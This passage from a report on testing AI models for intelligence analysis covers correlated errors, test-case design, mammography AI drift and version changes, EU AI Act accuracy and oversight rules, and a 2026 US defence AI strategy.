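These calculations also assume that errors on different cases are unrelated, but 30 judgements about one crisis may all depend on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose an agency collects 3,000 judgements, 30 on each of 100 crises, and errors within a crisis have a correlation of 0.2. By the formula for correlated opinions, the 3,000 judgements are worth only about 440 independent ones.

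Agencies could test models on invented cases with known answers, or on old cases from their archives. An invented case contains only the deceptions its author thought of. The outcome of an old case may be in the model's training data, even if the file is still secret. Live forecasting questions avoid both problems but leave out explanations and most secret subjects. An agency could still use all three to find bad models, since a model that often fails on invented cases probably won't do better on real ones, but it is much harder to show that a model is as good as the agency's analysts.

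### When the model or the world changes

A system that passes a test may fail it later, even if its developer changes nothing. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues also ran Google's system at 12 London screening sites in 2023 and 2024, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold for flagging a scan using scans from about eight years earlier. The system flagged 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. It could still tell cancers from healthy scans about as well as before, but the scanners, the women and the readers' habits had changed. After two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent.

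An update can reduce some of a system's errors but not others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of another mammography system. The share of cancers found at screening that received the highest risk score rose from 87.1 per cent with the older version to 93.5 per cent with the newer one. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the share stayed at about 45 per cent. A hospital that knew only the overall improvement might wrongly expect fewer missed cancers of both kinds. Language models can change much more, as the drop in Google's hallucination rates showed.

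An agency could keep using the version it tested, but it would miss later improvements and give adversaries longer to find deceptions that work on that version. Staff can check an update with less work by running both versions on the same cases and marking only those where the versions disagree, because the others can't affect which version is more accurate. If the versions disagree on 3 per cent of 6,000 cases, staff have 180 to mark, though somebody still has to know the right answers.

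### What the rules ask for

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the Pentagon's current AI strategy uses human reliability to decide whether an organisation may use AI. According to the European Commission's page on Article 15, the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their lives. Developers must state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's preamble, ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art, and does not mention human performance. A system could therefore be more accurate than people and still fall short if better systems were available. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, treats the meaning of "appropriate" accuracy as an open question.

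Article 14 of the Act separately requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override their output, stop them and stay alert to automation bias. These duties apply even when a system is more accurate than the people overseeing it.

The accuracy and oversight duties are not in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, partly because the technical standards for meeting the requirements were late. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

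Intelligence agencies may never have to meet these requirements. The European Commission confirms that the EU AI Act exempts AI designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An article on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. The same system for finding terrorists might be exempt at a spy agency but covered at a police force.

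Medical device rules don't generally require AI to match doctors. In the United States, makers of most AI devices show that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. However, researchers often compare screening systems with people. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, AI working alone found 2 per cent fewer cancers than two radiologists. The plausible range ran from 7 per cent fewer to 4 per cent more, close enough to meet the trial's standard for non-inferiority. American regulators let makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future updates and how the maker will test them. An intelligence agency could ask its AI suppliers for something similar.

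American defence policy puts more emphasis on speed. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy in which the secretary wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and to judge AI projects by how much staff use them and how they affect missions. The memo's heading "AI Model Parity" refers to keeping up with the latest models, not to matching people. The Pentagon's testing office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that methods for assessing AI are still emerging. Directive 203, the intelligence agencies' standard for written analysis, sets no maximum error rate for analysts or AI.

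The secretary also wants the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. To repeat the 5,900-case test for each new model by that deadline, staff would have to mark almost 200 judgements a day.
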